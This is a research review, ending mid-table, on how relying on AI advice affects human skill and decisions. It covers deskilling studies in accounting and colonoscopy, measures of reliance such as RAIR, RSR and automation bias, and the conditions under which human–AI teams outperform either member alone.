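*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes a Nordic accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees, which it calls AccComp. For seven years, the firm's accountants used software that automatically handled fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. This work involves tracking how each asset loses value under accounting rules and tax rules, which differ, and a mismatch that builds up over several years is hard to trace. When AccComp dropped the software to simplify its computer systems, experienced accountants discovered that they no longer knew how to do the job by hand and had to relearn it as they went.

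The researchers set out to ask about automation in general and conducted 25 interviews with 16 people, including some at the software's supplier, between 2016 and 2020. They describe a vicious circle in which reliance made the accountants complacent, so they paid less attention to what the software was doing, did less to maintain their own competence and checked its output less carefully. Their understanding faded, which made the software harder to do without. One accountant said that with automation "you don't really start to contemplate the deep origin of things". Neither staff nor managers necessarily noticed the decline while the software was running.

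Nobody had tested the accountants before the software arrived, so the study couldn't measure how much skill they lost. Its evidence is what they remembered and the trouble they had afterwards. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues regard skill erosion as harmless when technology has made the skill obsolete, and as a problem when people remain responsible for work they no longer understand.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

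Medicine has better numbers. During a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are better protected against cancer.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish clinics that introduced polyp-detecting software in late 2021. After that, the examination date determined whether the software was used. The study compared 795 examinations from the three months before the software was introduced with 648 unaided examinations from the three months after. The same 19 doctors performed both sets, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6.0 percentage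 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The result was similar after adjusting for patients' age and sex (odds ratio 0.69). The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

The clinics had also become busier. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), suggested that the heavier workload might explain the drop. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thought they might just have changed their habits. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, pointed out that the study did not report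 how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects how much they find.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter responding to the study, accepted the finding but proposed a kinder reading. Doctors may practise less of what the software does well and turn their attention to other parts of the examination. The letter calls this skill reallocation, and considers it unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is off or wrong. In their reply, the study's authors said that they had meant to generate a hypothesis, not settle the matter.

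A Norwegian trial has since tested it differently. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with detection software. The trial counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so its percentages can't be compared directly with the Polish ones.

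| Doctors | Unaided, before AI | With AI | Unaided, after AI arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (Budzyń and colleagues) | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Experienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (Pedersen and colleagues) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group showed a significant change between the two unaided periods. For experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), which is consistent with a small lasting decline but not with one as large as the Polish estimate. The inexperienced doctors' apparent improvement disappeared once the analysis adjusted for which doctor did each examination. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors, who all started with below-average rates, did very few examinations in the last period, which raised the group's overall figure.

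The two studies may both be right. When the researchers measured the Polish doctors' unaided work, those doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect might fade once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegian doctors also did no better with the software on, so they may never have relied on it much.

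Other research on colonoscopy is also reassuring, though limited. The 2025 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses a study by Okumura and colleagues, who found no decline in unaided detection over three years. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. But the study covered a single centre, and its team included developers of the software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that training with AI improved doctors' later colonoscopies, but it covered only six doctors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

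### How skill loss distorts the comparison

Even a temporary loss of skill can distort a measurement of how much AI helps. After the software arrived in the Polish clinics, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it, so the AI seems to have added 2.9 points. But before it arrived, the same doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations, 3.1 points more than they later did with AI.

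Let U₀ be the unaided score before people start using a system, U₁ their unaided score afterwards, and T their score with the system. Then

T − U₁ = (T − U₀) + (U₀ − U₁)

or, in this case, 2.9 = −3.1 + 6.0. The left-hand side is what a study finds if it starts after the system is in use. The first term on the right is the change since before adoption, and the second is the fall in unaided performance. Replacing T with the score of the AI alone gives the same equation for algorithmic advantage, so a system can extend its lead over people without becoming any more accurate.

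The Polish figures illustrate the problem but don't measure it reliably. The 3.1-point difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, and workload or the mix of patients may account for some of the 6.0-point difference. Still, Budzyń and colleagues raise the possibility that a similar decline in doctors' unaided performance has inflated the results of randomised trials. Zhou cites an analysis of 44 such trials in which the detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it. If the doctors in the unaided groups had been using AI on other patients, part of that gap might reflect this decline. Zhou notes that each trial would have to be checked to find out whether they had.

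The hundred cases from earlier show how easily this could go unnoticed. Suppose that, after a few years with the system, the person gets three more initial judgements wrong, all in cases where the AI is right, and then accepts its advice. Three cases move from pattern 111 to pattern 011. The final score is still 75 and the AI's is still 80, but the person's score without the AI has fallen from 70 to 67. The measured benefit of the advice has therefore risen from 5 right answers to 8, although the final decisions are no better.

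## Measuring how far advice changes decisions

The theory of technology dominance predicts who will come under a system's influence, but not how strong that influence will be. In 2023, Cabitza and colleagues set out to measure that strength by counting reliance patterns. Pattern 100 is automation bias, the harmful part of dominance, and pattern 011 is algorithm appreciation, the helpful part. Of the hundred cases in the first section, 3 show automation bias and 8 show algorithm appreciation.

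*Under What Influence*, by Campagner and colleagues, whose group includes Cabitza, expanded this into a set of 14 measures. Few researchers have adopted the approach. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when they should, and only two measured dominance. Ten used a pair of rates that Schemmer and colleagues devised, and the other ten compared the advice with the final decision without considering what the person first thought.

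### What simpler measures miss

The agreement rate, the share of final decisions that match the advice, includes cases in which the person already agreed with the AI. The switch fraction excludes those cases. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines it as the number of times the person switches to the AI's answer, divided by the number of initial disagreements. Here it is 11/30, or 37%. These switches gained 8 right answers and lost 3, but the fraction would be the same if they had gained 3 and lost 8, so it does not measure whether switching improved the decisions.

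For numerical judgements, researchers often use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = |final decision − initial judgement| / |advice − initial judgement|

Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 100 coats, an AI forecasts 140 and the manager settles on 110. The weight of advice is 10/40, or 0.25, because the manager moved a quarter of the way towards the forecast. This value doesn't depend on whether the forecast was accurate. It is 0.25 even if the shop sells 100 coats and the manager should have ignored the AI, or sells 140 and the manager should have followed it completely. On a yes-or-no question, the weight of advice can only be 0 or 1 when the person and the AI initially disagree, and it is undefined when they agree, because the denominator is zero.

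The names for the patterns add to the confusion. Raees and Papangelis list three sets of names. Pattern 011 is "correct AI reliance" in one set and "beneficial over-reliance" in another, even though the person was right to change their mind.

### Separate rates for right and wrong advice

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed one rate for right advice and another for wrong advice. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong judgements that the person corrects when the AI is right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of right judgements that the person keeps when the AI is wrong:

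RAIR = 011 / (011 + 010) = 8/20 = 0.40

RSR = 101 / (101 + 100) = 7/10 = 0.70

Someone who copied every answer from the AI would have a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who ignored it would have the reverse. Only a person who chose correctly in every disagreement would score 1 on both. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases of initial agreement because it is unclear whether someone who keeps their answer relied on the AI or on their own judgement.

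The researchers measured these rates in 200 people recruited online, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each participant judged 16 reviews, and after each one saw a program's verdict and could change their answer. The program was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose reviews on which it was right exactly half the time. One group also saw highlights showing which words had influenced the verdict. RAIR was 30% without the highlights and 39% with them, a difference of borderline significance (p = 0.05). RSR was 72% without them and 69% with them, which was not a significant difference. The highlights therefore seem to have helped people accept right advice without making them much more likely to accept wrong advice. Accuracy changed little after participants saw the verdicts, falling from 55.5% to 53.9% in the group without highlights and rising from 53.9%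 to 56.3% in the group with them.

Other explanations have moved the two rates in opposite directions. Casolin and colleagues found that explanations containing examples raised RAIR compared with explanations based on a case's features, but lowered RSR compared with no explanation. People followed more right advice than in the first comparison group, but also more wrong advice than in the second. A single combined figure can hide these opposing effects. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. Yet participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, and the experiment found no evidence that explanations helped them tell right advice from wrong. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) also separates how often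 people follow advice from how well they can judge when to follow it.

The two rates do not determine the final score, because that also depends on how many disagreements of each kind there are. In the hundred cases, the number of right final decisions is

60 + 20 × RAIR + 10 × RSR = 60 + 8 + 7 = 75

With an RSR of 0.70, the person would need a RAIR above 0.65 to score above the AI's 80. If the AI had instead been right in 10 of the disagreements and the person in 20, the person would have scored 78 with the same two rates.

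Schemmer and colleagues therefore add a separate yes-or-no test, under which reliance is appropriate only if it produces synergy. Neither group in their experiment passed it. Schemmer's paper uses the name "appropriateness of reliance" for the pair of rates, each of which can take any value from 0 to 1, but Campagner and colleagues criticise it as a combined measure that can only be 0 or 1.

### Strength, direction and bias

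Campagner and colleagues' main measures of influence use all the cases, including those where the person and the AI agreed from the start. In the table, N is the number of cases. The odds of a pattern are the number of cases that fit it divided by the number that don't, so a pattern that occurs in 3 of 100 cases has odds of 3/97.

| Measure | Formula | Value in the hundred cases |
|---|---|---|
| Dominance strength | All changes of mind / N | 11/100 = 0.11 |
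| Dominance orientation | (Changes to a right answer − changes to a wrong one) / all changes | (8 − 3)/11 = 0.45 |
| AI decision impact | Odds of a right final decision / odds of a right initial judgement | (75/25) / (70/30) = 1.29 |
| Automation bias | Odds of 100 / odds of 101 | (3/97) / (7/93) = 0.41 |
| Self-anchoring | Odds of 010 / odds of 011 | (12/88) / (8/92) = 1.57 |

Dominance strength measures how often people change their minds, and orientation measures whether the changes are for the better. Orientation runs from −1, when every change is a mistake, to +1, when every change is a correction. Multiplying the two gives the gain in accuracy over the human alone, here 0.11 × 0.45, or about 5 percentage points. The same gain could come from many changes that mostly cancel out or from a few that are nearly all corrections.

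A decision impact above 1 means that people make fewer errors with the AI than without it. The value of 1.29 therefore shows an improvement, but only over the unaided human. Putting the AI's own score of 80 into the formula gives (80/20) / (70/30), or 1.71. Comparing the assisted human with the AI alone gives (75/25) / (80/20), or 0.75, which means that the assisted human does worse. Decision impact can therefore establish augmentation, but a hospital deciding whether to let the system work alone would also need to compare the assisted human with the AI alone.

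The automation-bias ratio compares how often people give in to wrong advice with how often they resist it. Campagner and colleagues correctly state that it equals 0 when RSR is 1, but they are mistaken that it equals 1 when RSR is 0. When RSR is 0, pattern 101 never occurs, so the formula divides by zero. The ratio equals 1 when patterns 100 and 101 are equally common, which makes RSR 0.5.

At an automation bias ratio of 1, people give up half of the right judgements that wrong advice contradicts. In the hundred cases, the ratio is well below 1, but the person still gave up 3 of 10 such judgements. Campagner and colleagues nevertheless treat a ratio below or close to 1 as no significant sign of automation bias. Similarly, the self-anchoring ratio equals 1 when RAIR is 0.5, so the value of 1.57 means that the person rejected right advice more often than they used it to correct a mistake.

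Campagner and colleagues prefer their ratio to RSR partly because it uses all N cases, which they expect to reduce statistical uncertainty. But the extra cases help little, because only ten of the hundred show how the person responds when wrong advice contradicts a correct judgement. Adding 900 easy cases on which the person and the AI agreed would move the ratio from 0.41 to 0.43 and leave RSR at 0.70.

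### Confidence and chance

Advice can affect people without changing their answer. A doctor who suspects a fracture may become surer of it when the AI agrees. Campagner and colleagues try to include such effects in a measure they call appropriate reliance:

appropriate reliance = (011 + 101 + 001 + 111↑ + 000↓) / N

The upward arrow means the person became more confident in a right answer, and the downward arrow means they became less confident in a wrong one. In the hundred cases, the first three patterns contribute 15. Another 70 cases count only if confidence moved in the right direction, so the result could range from 0.15 to 0.85.

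A second measure, appropriate influence, compares this result with what chance would produce:

appropriate influence = 1 − (1 − appropriate reliance) / (1 − expected appropriate reliance)

The expected value assumes that the person's decisions and the AI's are independent, and that confidence is equally likely to rise or fall. A result of 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than chance, and a negative result is worse than chance.

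That assumption leaves out people whose confidence stays the same. A doctor who gives a right answer the top confidence rating cannot raise it when the AI agrees, so the case counts against appropriate reliance. If the person in the hundred cases never changes a confidence rating, appropriate reliance is 0.15. With 0.50 expected by chance, appropriate influence is 1 − 0.85/0.50, or −0.70, even though the advice raised the number of right decisions from 70 to 75. A strongly negative score may therefore mean only that people seldom changed their ratings.

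The influence index leaves confidence out. It measures how much closer people move to the AI's answers:

influence index = agreement between final decisions and AI − agreement between initial judgements and AI

Both terms use a statistic such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 when two sets of answers match only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always match. With the split between ill and healthy patients from the second section, alpha rises from 0.39 to 0.61, so the index is 0.22. A move towards wrong advice raises the index in the same way as a move towards right advice.

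### Four medical studies

Campagner and colleagues applied the measures to four studies in which clinicians judged each case, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. They report a total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the groups they describe add up to 314 people.

| | X-ray | ECG | Endoscopy | MRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 7 orthopaedists | 21 medical professionals | 274 specialists and trainees | 12 radiologists |
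| Cases | 12 images of the spine | 20 heart recordings | Up to 90 short videos of the bowel | 120 knee scans |
| AI | Trained model, 78% accurate | Simulated, 70% accurate | Simulated, 80% accurate | Simulated, 80% accurate |
| Agreement rate | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Dominance strength | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| Dominance orientation | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| AI decision impact | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.21 | 1.06 |
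| Automation bias | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Self-anchoring | 0.20 | 0.96 | 1.90 | 6.94 |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Appropriate influence | −0.22 | 0.04 | −0.05 | −0.59 |
| Influence index | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.00 |

The agreement rates for X-rays and MRI scans are almost identical, but the orthopaedists changed their minds four times as often as the radiologists. Agreement rates alone would not have shown this difference, which is the best argument for the more detailed measures.

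The MRI radiologists stand out for how seldom they used correct advice. When they were wrong and the AI was right, their odds of keeping their own judgement were nearly seven times their odds of accepting the AI's. They were also almost never misled by wrong advice. Campagner and colleagues suggest an information campaign to make such users more aware of what the technology can do. But the radiologists were right 79% of the time on their own and the AI was right 80% of the time, so deferring to it more often would have gained them very little unless they could also tell when it was right.

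The influence index of zero for this study is odd because the index was positive in every subgroup that Campagner and colleagues examined. They divided the radiologists' decisions into 12 overlapping subgroups by expertise, confidence, skill and type of advice, and the index ranged from 0.03 to 0.18. They do not explain the discrepancy, so the zero is weak evidence that the AI had no influence.

They also estimate how many decisions clinicians must make with the AI to avoid one error, and give 19 for the MRI study. Their other figures imply roughly 90, because strength times orientation (0.06 × 0.18) is a gain of only about one percentage point. They got 19 by applying a formula for clinical trials to the gain divided by the spread in the clinicians' unaided error rates. Dividing by the spread makes a small gain look large if those error rates are similar.

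The X-ray study has the highest influence index and the highest decision impact, but the second-lowest appropriate influence. The advice helped a great deal by one measure, but the appropriate influence score means that the orthopaedists relied on it less appropriately than chance would predict. The treatment of confidence may explain part of this difference. Appropriate influence is hard to interpret in the ECG study too, because the formula needs confidence ratings and the description of that study mentions none.

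A high influence index is not necessarily good, as the X-ray study shows. The index was 0.46 for the less confident orthopaedists and 0.16 for the more confident ones. But the less confident group changed their minds slightly more often for the worse than for the better, with an orientation of −0.06 against 0.54 for the more confident group. The advice also left them a little less accurate, with a decision impact of 0.92 against 2.86.

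This study is only an illustration, because its seven orthopaedists read 12 images each, making 84 decisions in total. An agreement rate of 75% on that many decisions has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Campagner and colleagues report margins of about one point for even smaller groups in this study, so their claims that the groups differ significantly are doubtful. The AI's accuracy is also uncertain. It cannot have scored 78% on these 12 images, because nine right answers would be 75% and ten would be 83%. Campagner and colleagues warn against generalising from the four studies, whose main purpose was to demonstrate the measures, and note that they did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

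In the ECG study, novices changed their minds in 25% of cases after seeing the AI's diagnosis and experts in 6%, which fits the theory of technology dominance. Novices also gained more, with a decision impact of 2.07 compared with 1.13 for experts. Relying on the AI was reasonable for novices, since it was right 70% of the time and participants averaged 56% without it.

Campagner and colleagues conclude from the MRI and ECG studies that explanations did not help and often made reliance worse. The ECG study is a poor test of this conclusion. A cardiologist wrote its explanations and deliberately made 40% of them wrong or not fully relevant, while participants believed the AI had produced them. Participants also saw each explanation only after reconsidering their answer in light of the AI's diagnosis, which left less for the explanation to change.

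The AI was simulated in every study except the X-ray one. Simulation lets researchers set how often the advice is wrong, and Raees and Papangelis found it in 7 of their 22 experiments. But automation bias and self-anchoring depend on how easily people can spot the AI's errors, so the values in the table may not apply to software that hospitals use.

### The effects of asking first

All these measures of influence need an initial judgement, which many workplaces never ask for. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, point out that people often see the AI's recommendation together with the case. They also warn that asking people for an answer first may anchor them to it. If so, the procedure produces some of the self-anchoring that researchers measure, and the radiologists in the MRI study might have accepted correct advice more often if they had seen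 it from the start.

If the person gives no initial judgement, researchers can record only whether the person followed the advice and whether it was right. In the hundred cases, the person followed right advice 68 times and wrong advice 13 times, and overrode right advice 12 times and wrong advice 7 times. From these figures, researchers can calculate the AI's score (68 + 12 = 80) and the final score (68 + 7 = 75), but they can't tell what the person would have decided alone. They can estimate the unaided score by randomly assigning some people to work without the AI. That would show the net gain of 5 right answers, but not the 8 corrections and 3 new mistakes behind it.

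Some changes of mind may also come from looking at a case a second time rather than from the advice. In the endoscopy study, clinicians watched each video once on their own and then again with the AI's markings. In the X-ray study, about a fifth of the changes of mind were made by orthopaedists whose first answer had matched the AI's. They were not following the advice, but their changes still count towards dominance strength as the AI's influence. A comparison group that reconsidered each case without advice would show how many changes happen anyway.

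Over time, even the initial judgement may stop being independent of the AI. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 people to decide whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, before and after seeing an AI's diagnosis. One version of the AI was trained on data with too many dengue cases. The researchers noticed that repeated use of the AI could shift the judgements people made before they saw its advice. Someone who had learned to answer like the AI would agree with it from the start and rarely change their mind, so dominance strength would fall as the AI's influence grew.

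## The case that people and AI together can beat either alone

An organisation that pays for both an expert and an AI system might reasonably expect better decisions than either would make alone. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) made this the standard for a human-AI team. If the person or the AI alone is at least as accurate as the two together, improving accuracy is not a reason to combine them.

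Bansal and colleagues listed eight earlier studies in which an AI explained its answers to the people it advised. No team in those studies outperformed both the people alone and the AI alone. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the AI, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. In another, the average error in estimating house prices was $331,000 for people alone, $232,000 for people with the AI and $200,000 for the AI alone.

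One likely reason was that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people. An AI that seldom errs leaves few mistakes for a person to catch, and the person may make the same ones. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as an average participant. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. In every version of the experiment, people with the AI outscored both people alone and the AI alone. Explaining the AI's answers did not improve results significantly more than showing its confidence, because explanations made people more likely to accept its advice, whether right or wrong.

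Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, reanalysed these data and found the result less robust than it first appeared. On every question that the AI got wrong, people with its advice did worse than people without it. The gains came almost entirely from questions that the AI got right, and were 21% to 38% of what people would have gained by always choosing correctly between the human and AI answers. So although the experiment shows that synergy is possible, it doesn't show that people could tell when the AI was wrong. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the questions as a sample from a larger pool, the team's lead over both members held for the reviews but not for the logic questions.

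### Different information and different abilities

A person and an AI can decide better together than alone only if they sometimes give different answers. *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2024) traces useful differences to two sources, information and ability. A radiologist can talk to the patient, while software that reads X-rays has only the image. Even when both look at the same image, their abilities differ, so they can make different mistakes.

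Two experiments each tested one source of this advantage. In the first, an AI estimated house prices from a table of data, and participants saw both its estimate and a photograph of the house, which was not part of the AI's data. In the second, people and AI classified the same images but had difficulty with different ones. In both experiments, people with the AI outperformed both people alone and the AI alone.

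Hemmer and colleagues also measure how much room for improvement a team has. They imagine 25 decisions, of which the AI gets 13 wrong and the person 15, including 5 that both get wrong. The AI makes fewer errors, so a team could improve on its better member by at most 13 right answers. It could gain 8 of these by following the person whenever only the person is right. The other 5 would require an answer that neither gave alone. A team that made 9 errors would have gained 4 of the possible 13.

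In the hundred cases from the first section, choosing well between the person's answer and the AI's could likewise correct 10 of the AI's 20 errors. Correcting the other 10 would require an answer that neither gave, which is easier to imagine when there are several options. In one of Hemmer and colleagues' examples, a radiologist suspects a malignant tumour and an AI finds no cancer. Comparing the evidence behind the two judgements might lead to the right diagnosis, a benign tumour.

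Even on a yes-or-no question, two sources of evidence can justify a decision that neither could justify alone. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect it in 70% of patients who have it and wrongly report it in 1% of those who don't. If only one of them examines a patient and reports the disease, the chance that the patient has it is 6.5%, because false alarms among the many healthy people far outnumber true cases. If both examine the patient and report the disease, the chance is 83.1%. A hospital that treats patients only when disease is more likely than not would therefore treat only those whom both had examined and found to have the disease.

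This calculation assumes that the doctor and the AI err independently. If the same shadow on a scan misled both, the second positive result would add little evidence.

### The exact conditions for synergy

Campagner and colleagues worked out exactly what has to happen for a team to beat both its members. Their conditions follow from counting the eight reliance patterns. Let each three-digit code stand for the number of cases with that pattern. Then:

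human with AI = 001 + 011 + 101 + 111

AI alone = 010 + 011 + 110 + 111

human alone = 100 + 101 + 110 + 111

Subtracting the AI's score from the team's removes the patterns in which both are right:

human with AI − AI alone = (001 + 101) − (010 + 110)

Doing the same with the human's score gives:

human with AI − human alone = (001 + 011) − (100 + 110)

Synergy means that both differences are positive. Moving the two patterns in which the person departs from a shared answer to the right-hand side gives Campagner and colleagues' most general result, their Theorem 4:

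101 − 010 > 110 − 001

011 − 100 > 110 − 001

On yes-or-no questions, 101 − 010 is the net number of right answers the person gains by overruling the AI, and 011 − 100 is the net number gained by switching to its answer. The right-hand side is the net number of right answers lost when the person and the AI agreed but the person then chose the opposite answer. There is synergy only if overruling and switching each gain more right answers than these reversals lose.

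People seldom reverse a shared answer. If they never do, 110 and 001 are both zero, and the conditions become much simpler:

101 > 010 (human correction)

011 > 100 (algorithmic correction)

If people never reverse an answer they share with the AI, synergy requires them to be right more often than wrong both when they overrule the AI (human correction) and when they switch to its answer (algorithmic correction). If they sometimes reverse a shared answer, and these reversals help at least as often as they hurt, the two conditions still guarantee synergy but are no longer necessary. For example, if a person overrules the AI rightly 7 times and wrongly 8 times, but also corrects 3 answers that both got wrong at first, the team gets 2 more cases right than the AI alone despite failing the test of human correction.

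When the AI is more accurate than the unaided person, human correction is enough for the team to beat both, provided that people keep the answers they share with the AI. Human correction makes the team more accurate than the AI, and therefore more accurate than the person. When the unaided person is more accurate, algorithmic correction is enough for the same reason.

Meehl's argument about broken legs implies the same test as human correction. Those who would let the system decide and those who prefer a team can therefore agree on what the person must do, while disagreeing about how often people do it. Human correction held in three of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined, and those three showed synergy.

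The derivation makes no assumptions about how people think or whether their errors are independent of the AI's. It needs only a ground truth and three scores from the same cases. But the conditions restate the result, so they cannot explain why a team succeeded or predict whether a new one will. Campagner and colleagues look for an explanation in metacognitive sensitivity, the ability to tell when one's own judgement is likely to be right. They expect it to make human correction more likely but don't equate the two.

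### What would restore synergy in the hundred cases

In the hundred cases, algorithmic correction holds (8 to 3), but human correction fails (7 to 12). Because the AI is more accurate than the person, the failure of human correction is enough to rule out synergy. The table shows how different changes in behaviour would affect the score.

| Change in behaviour | Right overrides (101) | Wrong overrides (010) | Final score |
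|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 12 | 75 |
| Resist all wrong advice | 10 | 12 | 78 |
| Accept right advice six more times | 7 | 6 | 81 |
| Overrule the AI only 9 times, rightly in 6 | 6 | 3 | 83 |
| Accept all advice | 0 | 0 | 80 |

To reach synergy, the person has to accept more of the AI's right answers. Eliminating automation bias would not be enough, because the person switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one only three times, and keeping those three answers would raise the score only to 78.

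A general increase in trust would not produce synergy either. If the person dropped overrides at random, the score would on average rise from 75 towards 80 as they dropped more, but it would never pass 80, because the remaining overrides would be no better than before. To beat the AI, the person has to drop the bad overrides and keep most of the good ones. In the fourth row, the person gives up ten overrides, nine of them wrong, and beats the AI by three.

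A person can respond correctly to advice more than half the time and still score below the AI alone. Suppose a person accepts right advice in 11 of 20 cases and resists wrong advice in 6 of 10. This meets Campagner and colleagues' definition of appropriate reliance, under which people accept right advice more often than they reject it, and reject wrong advice more often than they accept it. But the person overrules the AI wrongly 9 times and rightly only 6 times, so the final score is 77, below the AI's 80. Campagner and colleagues prove that appropriate reliance guarantees synergy only under further conditions, such as automation bias and self-anchoring being equally common, when people keep the answers on which they and the AI agree.

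Beating the AI also becomes harder as the AI improves. Suppose the AI is right in 27 of the 30 disagreements instead of 20, which raises its score to 87. A person who still resists wrong advice 70% of the time would make about two right overrides. To beat the AI, they would have to make fewer wrong overrides than right ones, which means accepting right advice more than 92% of the time, compared with 65% for the original AI. Campagner and colleagues call the failure to achieve synergy with a strong AI a "dominance trap" and suggest that such an AI discourages people from correcting it. Part of the difficulty is arithmetic, though, and would exist even if people behaved exactly as before.

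### No guarantee from confidence alone

When a person and an AI give different answers, a natural rule is to follow whichever is more confident. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) asked whether any such rule can be safe. They assume that the person and the AI each give a probability and that both are calibrated, so that when either reports a 70% chance of illness, the patient is ill 70% of the time. A fixed rule then turns the two probabilities into a yes or a no.

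They call a rule for combining the two parties' predictions reliable if it is never less accurate than the less accurate party, whatever the cases. This is a very weak requirement, but they prove that only rules that essentially always follow the same party meet it. Averaging the two probabilities or following the more confident party can therefore be less accurate than either party alone.

In an invented example, forty patients fall into four groups of ten, and the person and the AI each diagnose illness when they estimate its probability to be above 50%.

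| Patients | Person's probability | AI's probability | Patients who are ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 65% | 90% | 9 |
| 10 | 65% | 40% | 4 |
| 10 | 90% | 65% | 9 |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 4 |

The person and the system are both perfectly calibrated. The person, for instance, reports 65% for 20 patients, of whom 13 are ill. Each is right about 28 of the 40 patients. They disagree in the second and fourth groups, where one reports 65% and the other 40%. The 65% report is more confident because it is further from 50%, but following it gives the wrong diagnosis for 6 of the 10 patients in each of these groups, for a total of 26 right out of 40. Averaging the two reports also gives 26, because the average of 65% and 40% is just above 50% and so leads to the same diagnoses.

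A probability of 65% is correct across all the patients who receive it, but not for those the two parties disagree about. Calibration gives no information about this smaller group. Someone with records of past disagreements would know to follow the party reporting 40%, and would be right about 30 patients, more than either party alone.

The theorem's one exception is when a calibrated party is completely certain. Following that party is then always safe, because nothing the other reports could change the answer. Peng and colleagues suggest that one party could make the decisions while the other steps in only to correct obvious mistakes. A broken leg is roughly this kind of case. But the certainty has to be justified, and 95% certainty is not enough for a guarantee.

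The theorem shows only that no such rule can safely produce synergy on every set of cases. A rule may still produce it on many sets, so Campagner and colleagues go too far when they take the theorem to mean that synergy is generally impossible for such rules. Peng and colleagues suggest two ways around the limit: independent errors, as in Condorcet's 1785 theorem on jury votes, and data on how the two parties' predictions relate to each other and to the truth. They put more hope in the data because nobody can generally ensure that a person and an AI err independently.

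### Counting the same evidence twice

Amin and colleagues examine what happens when people wrongly treat the AI's opinion as independent of their own. In their model, a person estimates an unknown number, such as how many coats a shop will sell. The world contains many equally informative clues, each with its own random error. The person and the AI each average the clues they have, and some clues belong to both. The loss is the average squared error of the estimate.

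A person who knew exactly how the two sets of clues overlapped could never do worse by seeing the AI's estimate, since they could give it the right weight or ignore it. Amin and colleagues instead assume correlation neglect, which means the person knows how reliable each estimate is but combines them as if they shared no clues, so any shared clues count twice.

Precision is one divided by the variance of an estimate's error, so a higher precision means a better estimate. Let τ₀ be the precision of what people know before seeing any clues, τ_H that of the person's clues, τ_A that of the AI's clues, and λ the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The losses are:

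human alone = 1 / (τ₀ + τ_H)

AI alone = 1 / (τ₀ + τ_A)

human with AI = 1/T + 2λτ_A/T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

The term 1/T is the loss if the person and the AI shared no clues, and the rest is the penalty for overlap. The table shows the effect of this penalty. It assumes that the person has 50 clues, background knowledge is worth another 50, and the person already has 60% of the AI's clues. The precision of 50 clues is set to 1. The last column gives the loss for a person who correctly allows for the overlap.

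| AI's clues | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI, double counting | Human with AI, allowing for overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
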